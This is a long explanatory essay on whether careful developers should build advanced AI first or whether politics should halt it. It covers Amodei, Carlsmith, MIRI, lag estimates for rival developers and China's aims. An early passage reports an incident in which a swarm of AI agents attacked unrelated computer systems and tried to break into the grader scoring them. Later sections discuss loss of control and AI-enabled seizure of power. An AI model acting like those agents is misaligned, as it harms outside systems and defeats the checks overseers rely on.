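# Should careful developers build advanced AI first, or should politics stop unsafe development?

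## What are the two sides arguing about?

The two sides mostly agree that artificial intelligence (AI) systems well beyond today's could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They disagree about whether careful developers should build such systems first or governments should stop their development. Some people work on building them anyway because they expect less careful people to do it otherwise and doubt that any government will prevent it. Others reply that the careful builders are themselves a large part of the danger, and that governments can and should halt or slow the work. People who consider the danger imaginary have little reason to join the dispute, but those who are officials, investors or company heads have considerable influence over its outcome.

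The builders openly acknowledge the danger. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that they were not confident it would go well. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. The build-first argument is the builders' explanation for why they continue despite these risks.

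### The basic terms

In this dispute, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. US government documents now use the term more broadly. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so in those documents the phrase covers any AI, including spam filters.

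Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They increasingly use AI to do the research that produces more capable AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, both developers and everyone else, including legislators, have less time to respond.

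Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, however competent it is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives an example from that year, the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same disposition.

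The last term, "determined actor", means a state, company or group that will build dangerous AI despite warnings, norms or laws because it expects to benefit. Such an actor need not be malicious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes one who does not believe in the risk of misalignment. This actor rushes ahead whatever others do, and would not want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

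### The build-first argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone will build advanced AI.
2. Politics cannot stop them in time.
3. The outcome is safer if careful developers lead.
4. Taking part does not make matters worse by more than it helps.

Therefore, careful developers should build advanced AI.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defends the first two premises together. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the idea of stopping its development is "fundamentally untenable". Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian states would continue, and he sees no way to force them to stop.

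The words "in time" matter in the premise about politics because a person can believe that governments would eventually act and still believe that they will act too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that four years ago AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code the big AI companies use. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found the US Congress divided and inactive, and judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. This is a journalist's forecast based on one month of one country's politics, but the premise rests on this sort of evidence.

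People often conflate two reasons for thinking the outcome is safer if careful developers lead. The first is that a developer who is well ahead can slow down and work on safety without falling behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and notes that the developer gets only as much time as the lead is long. The second is influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a successful company with good safety practices pushes competitors to match them, because recruits and customers notice the difference. He calls this a "race to the top", and denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. Slowing down to work on safety requires a long lead over the next developer, while influence requires competitors who care about recruits and reputation, and a determined actor may care about neither.

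The argument for taking part assumes that doing so causes no net harm. Amodei himself concedes one harm. He writes that a company does more to raise others' standards when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The argument therefore holds only if the good the company does outweighs the harm from that acceleration.

### The opposing argument

The reply has the same form.

1. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.
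2. Each new builder adds pressure to hurry.
3. No private group has the authority to take this risk for everyone.
4. A political halt is feasible enough to be the better aim.

Therefore, people who fear the danger should work for a halt and should not build.

A political halt here means an enforced law or treaty that stops the most dangerous AI development. It would not have to affect the AI that people already use.

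The present lack of knowledge is serious because, as Carlsmith argues, safety progress takes time, and humanity loses if each stage of development leaves too little time to make the next one safe. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His belief can be consistent with the present lack of knowledge, because something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it. The two sides differ mainly over whether people should learn how by building.

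Some of the best testimony that AI developers are under pressure to keep going comes from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published the text of a statement that says each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The builders cite this pressure as a reason they need government help, while their opponents see it as a reason they shouldn't have added another competitor.

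The premise about authority is different because it would hold even if the careful builders were as careful as they say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who should set the speed of AI development and whether the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. He also points out that Amodei is chief executive of the company winning the commercial race, and Karpf would rather stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

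Karpf rejects the idea that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. Carlsmith gives a more specific reason to think restraint is possible. Frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing hardware from a very particular supply chain, which gives governments something concrete to control. "Feasible enough" in the premise does not mean likely. Someone who thinks a halt has a modest chance of working may still prefer it if they think building advanced AI has a worse chance of going well.

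### Facts, predictions and moral claims

Only some of these premises are about present or past facts. One is whether anybody now knows how to make superintelligence safe, and another is whether new builders have already made the others hurry. Much of the question of whether the careful companies have done more good than harm so far is also factual. All three are hard to measure, and the last requires guessing what would have happened without the careful companies.

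Both sides rely on predictions. Those who want careful developers to build first predict that someone will build advanced AI, that politics cannot stop them in time, and that careful leadership makes the outcome safer. Those who want a political halt predict that one is feasible. The prediction about careful leadership is more complicated because it compares two futures, at most one of which will happen. History and experiments can only make these predictions more or less plausible.

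The claim about authority is moral, so no measurement of risk could settle it, though the size of the risk affects how much the claim matters. The build-first argument also needs a moral premise, usually unstated, to get from "the outcome is safer" to "careful developers should build". The premise is roughly that a person ought to do whatever leaves the world at lower risk, even if this means creating some of the risk personally. Not everyone accepts that. Carlsmith's reasons for dropping out of the race include deciding that it is unacceptable to destroy humanity oneself, even if someone else is going to do it anyway. The opposing argument also contains an unstated value judgement, because calling a halt "the better aim" requires deciding how much the harm from delay matters. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, counts such lost benefits against stopping.

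Claims from the two lists can both be true. It could be that someone will build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to make it safe, which is the situation that frightens both sides most. The two sides disagree most directly over whether politics can stop the work in time. Carlsmith shows with an example how much depends on this. Suppose a country believes that extinction is 50% likely if it builds superintelligence itself and 60% likely if a rival builds it first. If both went slower, the eventual risk would be 10%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

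If the rival is certain to rush, the country should rush too, because rushing lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50% and the country prefers its own victory to the rival's. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Suppose outright victory is worth 1 and extinction 0. Rushing is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the world the two would share. Restraint is better whenever the country values that shared world at more than about 0.56. So whether the same country, with the same values and fears, should build or refrain depends on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith adds that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, which is a problem for the build-first side. If enough capable people assume that politics will fail and act accordingly, they make its failure more likely.

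### Accident, misuse and seizure of power

"Catastrophe" covers at least three different things in this debate, and both arguments change in strength from one to the next.

In an accident, developers lose control of a misaligned system and it does harm that nobody wanted. The builder's nationality and motives do not prevent this. A careful developer who does not know how to align a superintelligence may lose control of it just as a careless one would, so the argument against building first is strongest here. The risk of accidents also gives rivals a shared interest in restraint, because an accident could kill the winner of the race along with the losers. But a rival who does not believe in the risk will see no such reason for restraint.

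Misuse happens when a person uses a working AI to cause harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Making the AI more obedient to its user does not prevent this. Amodei says prevention depends on which safeguards the developer puts in place and how it tests them. This is a problem for the build-first side, because one capable model with poor safeguards may be enough to cause the harm, even if a careful company leads the field. Amodei answers that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defence. A halt that covered every developer would prevent anyone from gaining the most dangerous future abilities, but a halt that covered only careful developers would deprive defenders of tools without taking any from attackers.

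A government, company or small group could use obedient AI to seize power and dominate everyone else. Who builds advanced AI first matters most for this risk, which is much of why the build-first argument appeals to governments. Amodei's first reason against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But the same danger exists with any winner, including a careful company that answers to no electorate. Some kinds of halt carry it too. Carlsmith worries that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that restraint could unwisely give ground to authoritarian regimes.

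### Four positions on one scale

Most people in the debate fall somewhere between the two arguments, depending on how much outside restraint they would place on the growth of AI capabilities.

President Trump is the most powerful person at one end of the debate, where the aim is to build quickly and win. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He allowed that some guardrails were possible, but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces". He shares the build-first side's expectation that others will build advanced AI but not its fear of AI, so he puts little emphasis on developers being careful.

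Building carefully is Anthropic's policy for its own conduct. A company can do this alone, without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

Building under an agreed pace requires other developers to take part. The best-known advocate of this position is again Amodei, who since September 2026 has called for companies and governments to slow the growth of capabilities together so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, publicly agreed with him. Amodei can consistently hold two of the four positions because one concerns what his company does and the other concerns the rules he wants. He distinguishes slowing down from stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

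The most restrictive position is a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, supports a halt and has drafted a treaty to implement it. Proposals for a halt vary, and the most extreme would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely. Carlsmith objects that this version doesn't address how alignment research could continue during the time the halt is supposed to provide for it, which is one of the trickiest problems. He wants society to develop the means to slow or stop AI development and be ready to use them, but he disagrees with those who would give up technical safety work to campaign almost exclusively for restraint. His position is somewhere between an agreed pace and a halt.

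## Who first made the case for building safe AI, and who has changed their mind?

People made both arguments long before any company could build advanced AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, trace the call to give up such machines to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who wanted "war to the death" proclaimed against them. The modern dispute is easier to follow from 2000, when a well-known engineer called for a stop and his critics replied that only careful developers would obey.

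### Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the construction of machines from individual molecules). He thought they differed from nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves and required no rare materials or large facilities, so someone with the right knowledge could do damage that previously only a state could do.

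Joy rejected the idea of building defences first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the living world, and that developing shields against the other technologies would be at least as dangerous as the threats. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", meaning limits on the most dangerous technologies and on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

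He expected this to be difficult because military and commercial uses of these technologies are hard to separate. Inspectors would need unprecedented access to private companies, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. His main evidence that it could work was that the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and that treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed.

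Joy also described how the American atomic bomb project outlived its original purpose. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the work out of fear that Hitler might get the bomb. After Germany surrendered, some physicists suggested stopping, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the new United Nations should know about atomic weapons. Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum, since the first test was close. This is one man's reading of the history, but it identifies a risk that a project started because of a rival may continue after the rival drops out.

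The philosopher Max More replied in May 2000 in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, because six billion people would not agree to forgo such large medical, material and military benefits, and nuclear weapons had spread even though they were comparatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it meant "disarming the responsible" while hateful or power-hungry people carried on. He had some sympathy for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's milder idea of giving up particular dangerous designs and continuing with the rest. But he expected less cautious developers to refuse even that, and concluded that open societies should speed up.

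More had already made most of the build-first argument, though his values differ from those of many people who use it now. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, given the value of knowledge and progress and the billions of people who suffer from disease and ageing. Someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction therefore can't simply adopt his conclusion. More also assumed that responsible people could use advanced technology to defend everyone else, which Joy had explicitly denied. He listed defences worth working on, such as faster decoding of engineered germs, but gave little reason to expect them to keep up with attacks.

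### Yudkowsky's case for a small, careful group

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000 under another name, thought that AI itself might provide the defence, provided somebody first worked out how to make it benevolent. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had described the design features that such an AI would need. In a later chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2008) asked who would have to cooperate for humanity to get through safely. He sorted strategies into three kinds:

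- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so one person or small group can defeat it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a legislature or the countries of the world.
- A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money for a specific task.

He argued that the kind of strategy that could work depended on how powerful a single AI could become. If no single AI could cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of friendly AIs could protect people from the rest, a majoritarian strategy might be enough. For instance, a law could make researchers publish their safety plans, or penalise those whose AIs did damage.

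Suppose instead that the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, gains a decisive advantage. An unfriendly AI with that advantage can wipe out humanity, and a friendly one can prevent a hostile AI from doing so. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. It makes a local strategy possible in principle, because only one group has to succeed. That group would have to solve a very hard problem on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

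In his worst case, a single AI can destroy humanity, and no friendly AI can stop people from building more destructive ones. Only unanimous restraint would help, and he thought that was impossible, so in that case "we are doomed". He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs eventually turns up.

Yudkowsky favoured the local strategy partly for practical reasons. A political movement can take decades and needs luck, and history books mostly leave out the ones that failed. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change. Halting a technology was harder still, because it tended to require unanimity.

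His other reason was that he thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely, although he said he could not calculate this precisely. He argued that plans made for slow-growing AI would fail catastrophically if a jump came, while preparing for a jump that never came would do little harm, since researchers could use the same work to make most AIs friendly.

This is a good argument for doing safety research early, but a weaker one for building the most capable systems, because building them can spur competitors and theoretical work mostly does not. The distinction made little practical difference in 2008, when MIRI was nowhere near building such a system. Yudkowsky also allowed for the opposite conclusion. He compared humans facing a superintelligence to wolves facing people with guns, and wrote that the only defence the comparison suggested was not to build a hostile AI, "which is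 also excellent advice".

Yudkowsky and Joy both expected attack to be easier than defence. Yudkowsky noted that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. Joy concluded that we should relinquish both nanotechnology and robotics, while Yudkowsky wanted friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because the AI could help people cope with what came next. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if someone can make the AI friendly in time.

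### The options as they stood in 2014

By the time Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the field, it had produced dozens of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Some proposals were for society as a whole, some would confine or police an AGI from outside, and some would build safety into its design. MIRI had announced an earlier version of the survey as a report.

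The two authors rejected relinquishment. They knew of no general-purpose technology comparable to AGI that people had given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect that to happen. They were more favourable to regulation, largely because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. But regulation would have to be global, and a country that limited its own research might give others a reason to hurry. They also relayed a suggestion that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. By then there might be too little time to negotiate a treaty.

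They also worried about competition between companies. They cited the economist James Miller, who expected each additional AGI developer to make the others more willing to take risks, since each could reason that someone else would take the risk first. So the objection that careful builders add to this pressure was published before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

They also argued that making some AGIs safe is not enough, because a solution must ensure that nearly all the others are safe or unable to do much harm. Yudkowsky's first mover meets this requirement, if it works at all, because a friendly superintelligence would stop the dangerous AGIs. A company that is only a few months ahead would still need some way to affect what its competitors build.

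The survey also contains an early version of Carlsmith's point that governments could restrain AI through its hardware. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in computer chips depends on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily target and nobody could build in secret. Anthony Berglas went further and proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones. He later told the authors that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or prevent AGI, so he changed his mind in the opposite direction from MIRI, which changed its position later.

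### OpenAI: someone other than Google

Companies soon began to act on the build-first argument. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the argument to Elon Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, which became public through their later lawsuit. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known company working towards AGI.

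In the rest of the message, included in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could recruit many of the top fifty or so people, and suggested that a nonprofit structure could make the technology belong to the world while staff were paid as they would be at a start-up.

Altman asserts here that politics cannot stop AI and that it matters who builds it first, but he doesn't explain why a rival to Google would build anything safer. His remedy concerned ownership, which bears on the danger that one company gains too much power but doesn't directly address the danger that a developer loses control of its own system. The Manhattan Project was also a little unfortunate as a model, given what Joy had written about it.

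Musk and Altman did discuss control. The trial exhibits listed by The Verge include an exchange about a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November 2015 he suggested an independent nonprofit that would focus on "the positive advent of strong AI distributed widely to humanity" and try to earn more than it spent.

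Later accounts of this period deserve more caution because Musk and Altman ended up in court. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI said Musk had left after failing to get majority ownership and full control. That may be right, but OpenAI was a defendant arguing its case. In the same post, it called it critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI, whereas in 2015 Altman had named a company as the rival to beat and had wanted the technology to belong to the world.

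### Anthropic: a bet on working at the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In its *Core Views* of March 2023, Anthropic wrote that AI's largest effects might begin within the coming decade. It admitted good reasons for scepticism, since almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". Anthropic said it had not set out its strategy earlier because its motto had been "show, don't tell", and it had preferred to publish safety research until wider awareness of AI progress made such a statement timely.

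The document gives a reason for building that is missing from Altman's email. Some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers who never work with such systems may be unable to solve those problems. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could also speed up dangerous technology. The argument does not depend entirely on a race, because a careful group might need powerful models to study even if nobody else were about to build them, though it could then take its time.

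A later passage in Anthropic's voice is closer to the standard argument. It describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", having safety-focused developers at the frontier is better than leaving it to others. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quoted the passage in December 2025 but was unimpressed, and thought the greater danger was that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology.

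Matuschak objected to the *Core Views* in more detail in *Anthropic*, his notes on the document. He found no discussion of incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also found no account of how Anthropic's work would change what other developers did. Readers in 2023 were therefore being asked to take a good deal on trust. Amodei has since supplied such an account in the "race to the top", a claim about competitors' behaviour that evidence can support or undermine.

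The foundings of OpenAI and Anthropic also fit Carlsmith's warning about self-fulfilling expectations. Altman helped start OpenAI because he thought Google might otherwise build advanced AI first. OpenAI then became one of the developers that Anthropic's founders had to take into account, and anyone making the same case for a new developer today can also point to Anthropic.

### Why MIRI gave up on building

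MIRI once had a plan much like the builders'. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed strategy with Dario Amodei and two other outsiders. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it".

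He was open to a group other than MIRI building the AI, but he thought the builders would need to care far more about safety than existing AI projects did, and to design for it from the beginning. He doubted that giving safety results to a careless project at the last minute would work. Muehlhauser added that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and other algorithms, very different from what someone would build with safety in mind.

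Amodei questioned this. He doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because some of its parts were learned systems whose workings nobody could inspect, and he asked at what level of a system its overall goals began to matter. Jacob Steinhardt, another of the outsiders, thought researchers might be able to add safety later in development if they did more technical work first. Yudkowsky said he could accept a learned vision system as a component. He feared systems that could modify themselves and whose design did not protect their goals, and he suggested that making some of them useful might take another fifty years of research.

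Developers then took roughly the route that Muehlhauser had called quickest, training ever larger neural networks rather than building a superintelligence from parts designed to be understood. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, in that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their focus. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

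MIRI gave up the premise that the outcome is safer if careful developers lead. It still expects somebody to build superintelligence unless governments intervene, and it still thinks most developers are far too careless. But it no longer believes that any group, including its own, can learn to align a superintelligence before someone builds one. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with MIRI's Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies to careful developers too.

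MIRI's view of politics changed less. In its 2024 statement, MIRI said that the public and policymakers had become more open to the subject after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but it remained pessimistic about getting an agreement. It turned to politics mainly because the technical plan looked worse. In the terms of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the local strategy had failed, and a halt was the only way left to stop taking the risk.

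The chapter classed a halt as a strategy that usually needs everyone's cooperation, and MIRI's current plan depends on AI being an exception. Branwen's point about chip factories suggests that it could be. If the countries that control the chip supply can restrain other countries, the plan needs a powerful coalition instead of universal consent.

The reversal is some evidence against building first, since it came from people who had wanted that strategy to work and had spent years on it. But MIRI mostly tested its own approach, working out the theory of a safe design in advance. Anthropic has bet that people can make large learned systems safe by studying and correcting them as they grow more capable, an idea Yudkowsky already doubted in 2013. MIRI's failure does not show that this is impossible, but it removes what was once the main alternative for anyone who hoped to build superintelligence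 safely.

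## If careful developers stopped, would someone else build it anyway?

Someone else would keep building, at least for now. If one careful company stopped, its American competitors would probably reach the same capabilities within weeks or a few months. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would probably need six months to a year to match today's leading American models. They might need longer, because some of their progress comes from those models. It is much harder to say whether anyone would eventually build superintelligence if the leading countries agreed not to.

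### Why the timing matters

The build-first argument requires that someone else would build advanced AI soon, but people often defend this premise by saying that someone will build it eventually, which may well be true. The argument therefore depends on the lag, the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it. If the lag were thirty years, a careful company could stop and leave the world that long to work on safety, but stopping would achieve very little if the lag were three weeks.

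Suppose the leader is 24 months from a dangerous capability, and its closest rival is two months behind and moving at the same speed. If the leader stops today, the rival gets there in 26 months, so the leader gives up its lead to delay the danger by two months. If the rival is twelve months behind, the delay is twelve months. If several companies stop together, the delay depends on how soon the first of the remaining developers would get there.

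In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. Pausing alone would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation they thought was missing. They also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

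Anthropic makes money by not pausing, so its view that others would build advanced AI anyway deserves some suspicion. But outsiders can measure how close its competitors are, and their measurements mostly support that view. The prediction that a pause by one company would not lead to wider action is less certain, because no leading company has tried it. A company that gave up a fortune because it thought its product was too dangerous might persuade people who were not persuaded by essays.

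A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. According to Anthropic, the length of the software tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the models of a developer four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader's can, falling to an eighth as long for a developer a year behind.

### How far behind are the followers?

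Much of the public evidence concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The strongest are Chinese, so they give a rough idea of how far China trails. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind when they came out.

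This method looks backwards, so it can understate the lag if the leader has recently jumped ahead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) therefore also estimated how long the followers would take to reach the leader's current level. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, from July 2026, was about five months behind by the backward-looking method. But scaling01 expected Moonshot to take about eight and a half months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The second figure is more relevant to a company thinking of stopping.

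Moonshot seems to have been a little quicker than that. In early November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores above Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index. scaling01 had rated Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview, which suggests that Moonshot took about seven months to match Mythos Preview, although the two writers used different indexes. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have also trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

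Estimates of how far some models lag behind others depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably more informative. In hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", but warned that AI was outgrowing the tests.

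Most of these estimates fall between three and ten months. They compare models the public can use, and Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If American companies hold back their best models longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than these estimates.

### Rival American companies

The competitors best placed to replace a careful American company are other American companies. In February and March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro came out within four weeks. Their overall scores in Epoch AI's data are less than two points apart, well within the margin of error. In April, Meta's Muse Spark scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. On these figures, a halt by any one of these companies that spring would have delayed the frontier by at most two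 months.

AI companies are motivated mainly by profit, and many of the people who run them also believe that AI's benefits exceed its risks. They need a great deal of money. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025. That many calculations would cost about $700 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each and run at 40% of their top speed. Staff, experiments and failed runs would be extra.

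These companies might stop if their competitors did too. Some of their leaders have endorsed a joint slowdown, and a company that would join one, or obey a law, might still carry on if only one competitor stopped. The small gap between American companies is therefore a good reason to doubt that one company stopping alone would achieve much, but it is no reason to think that a law would fail.

### Chinese developers

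If all the American companies stopped, Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek would take the lead. They also want to make money, and their government has reason to support them for the sake of security and prestige. Few others are in a position to compete. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest.

Chinese developers' main difficulty is getting chips. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions. Trade data suggest that smugglers have moved about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that Chinese developers'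 lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

Chinese developers have nevertheless done a lot with limited hardware. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot got a similar result with much less computation. A shortage of chips slows such a developer but doesn't stop it from competing.

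### Is the race inevitable?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questioned this reasoning in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without properly considering it. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off armed, whatever the other side does. But if the first superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, including the people who built it, then building it first is not a victory. Anyone who understands this has a selfish reason to hold back, even without an agreement. Grace also pointed out that people have largely left other valuable technologies alone.

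Grace's argument works best on people who share her view of the danger, and a determined actor may not share it. Even a company that does can approach superintelligence without ever deciding to race, by selling each slightly better model at a profit and judging each time that the next one will be safe enough. But Grace is right that a race consists of people's decisions, and evidence can change what those people want.

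China is the rival Americans mention most often, but it may not be racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China was not publicly talking or acting as if it meant to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if their government believes that story.

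Chinese companies' behaviour since then fits this reading fairly well. Moonshot gave its best model to the Americans in November 2026, and the Chinese government would probably not have let it do so if it expected superintelligence to settle the world's balance of power. This is weak evidence, though, because a model that trails the frontier by two months contains few secrets worth keeping. Some Chinese companies also keep models to themselves, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

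There are other reasons for caution. Rendall and colleagues rely on what China does in public, and a secret programme might leave few public signs in its early years. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. And if Chinese developers train smaller models than American ones, that may be because they lack chips rather than ambition. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

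Even if the Chinese government isn't trying to race, the modest form of the first premise still holds, because Moonshot and its competitors have commercial reasons to keep improving their models and would continue if Anthropic stopped. China's aims matter more to the second premise, about politics, because a government that isn't trying to win has more reason to sign an agreement and make its own companies comply with it.

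### States acting in secret

A government might build advanced AI in secret because it feared a rival would get there first or wanted a military advantage. The most prominent proposal for a government project so far has been public. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI with the full range of human abilities.

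A secret project would need chips, electricity and some of the few people who know how to train frontier models. The Malaysian figure of $3 billion is enough to buy about 100,000 H100 chips at around $30,000 each. In just under five months, a single project running all of them at 40% of their top speed could perform as many calculations as Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4. In practice, smugglers supply many different buyers, and a project that had the chips would still need to know how to train a frontier model on them.

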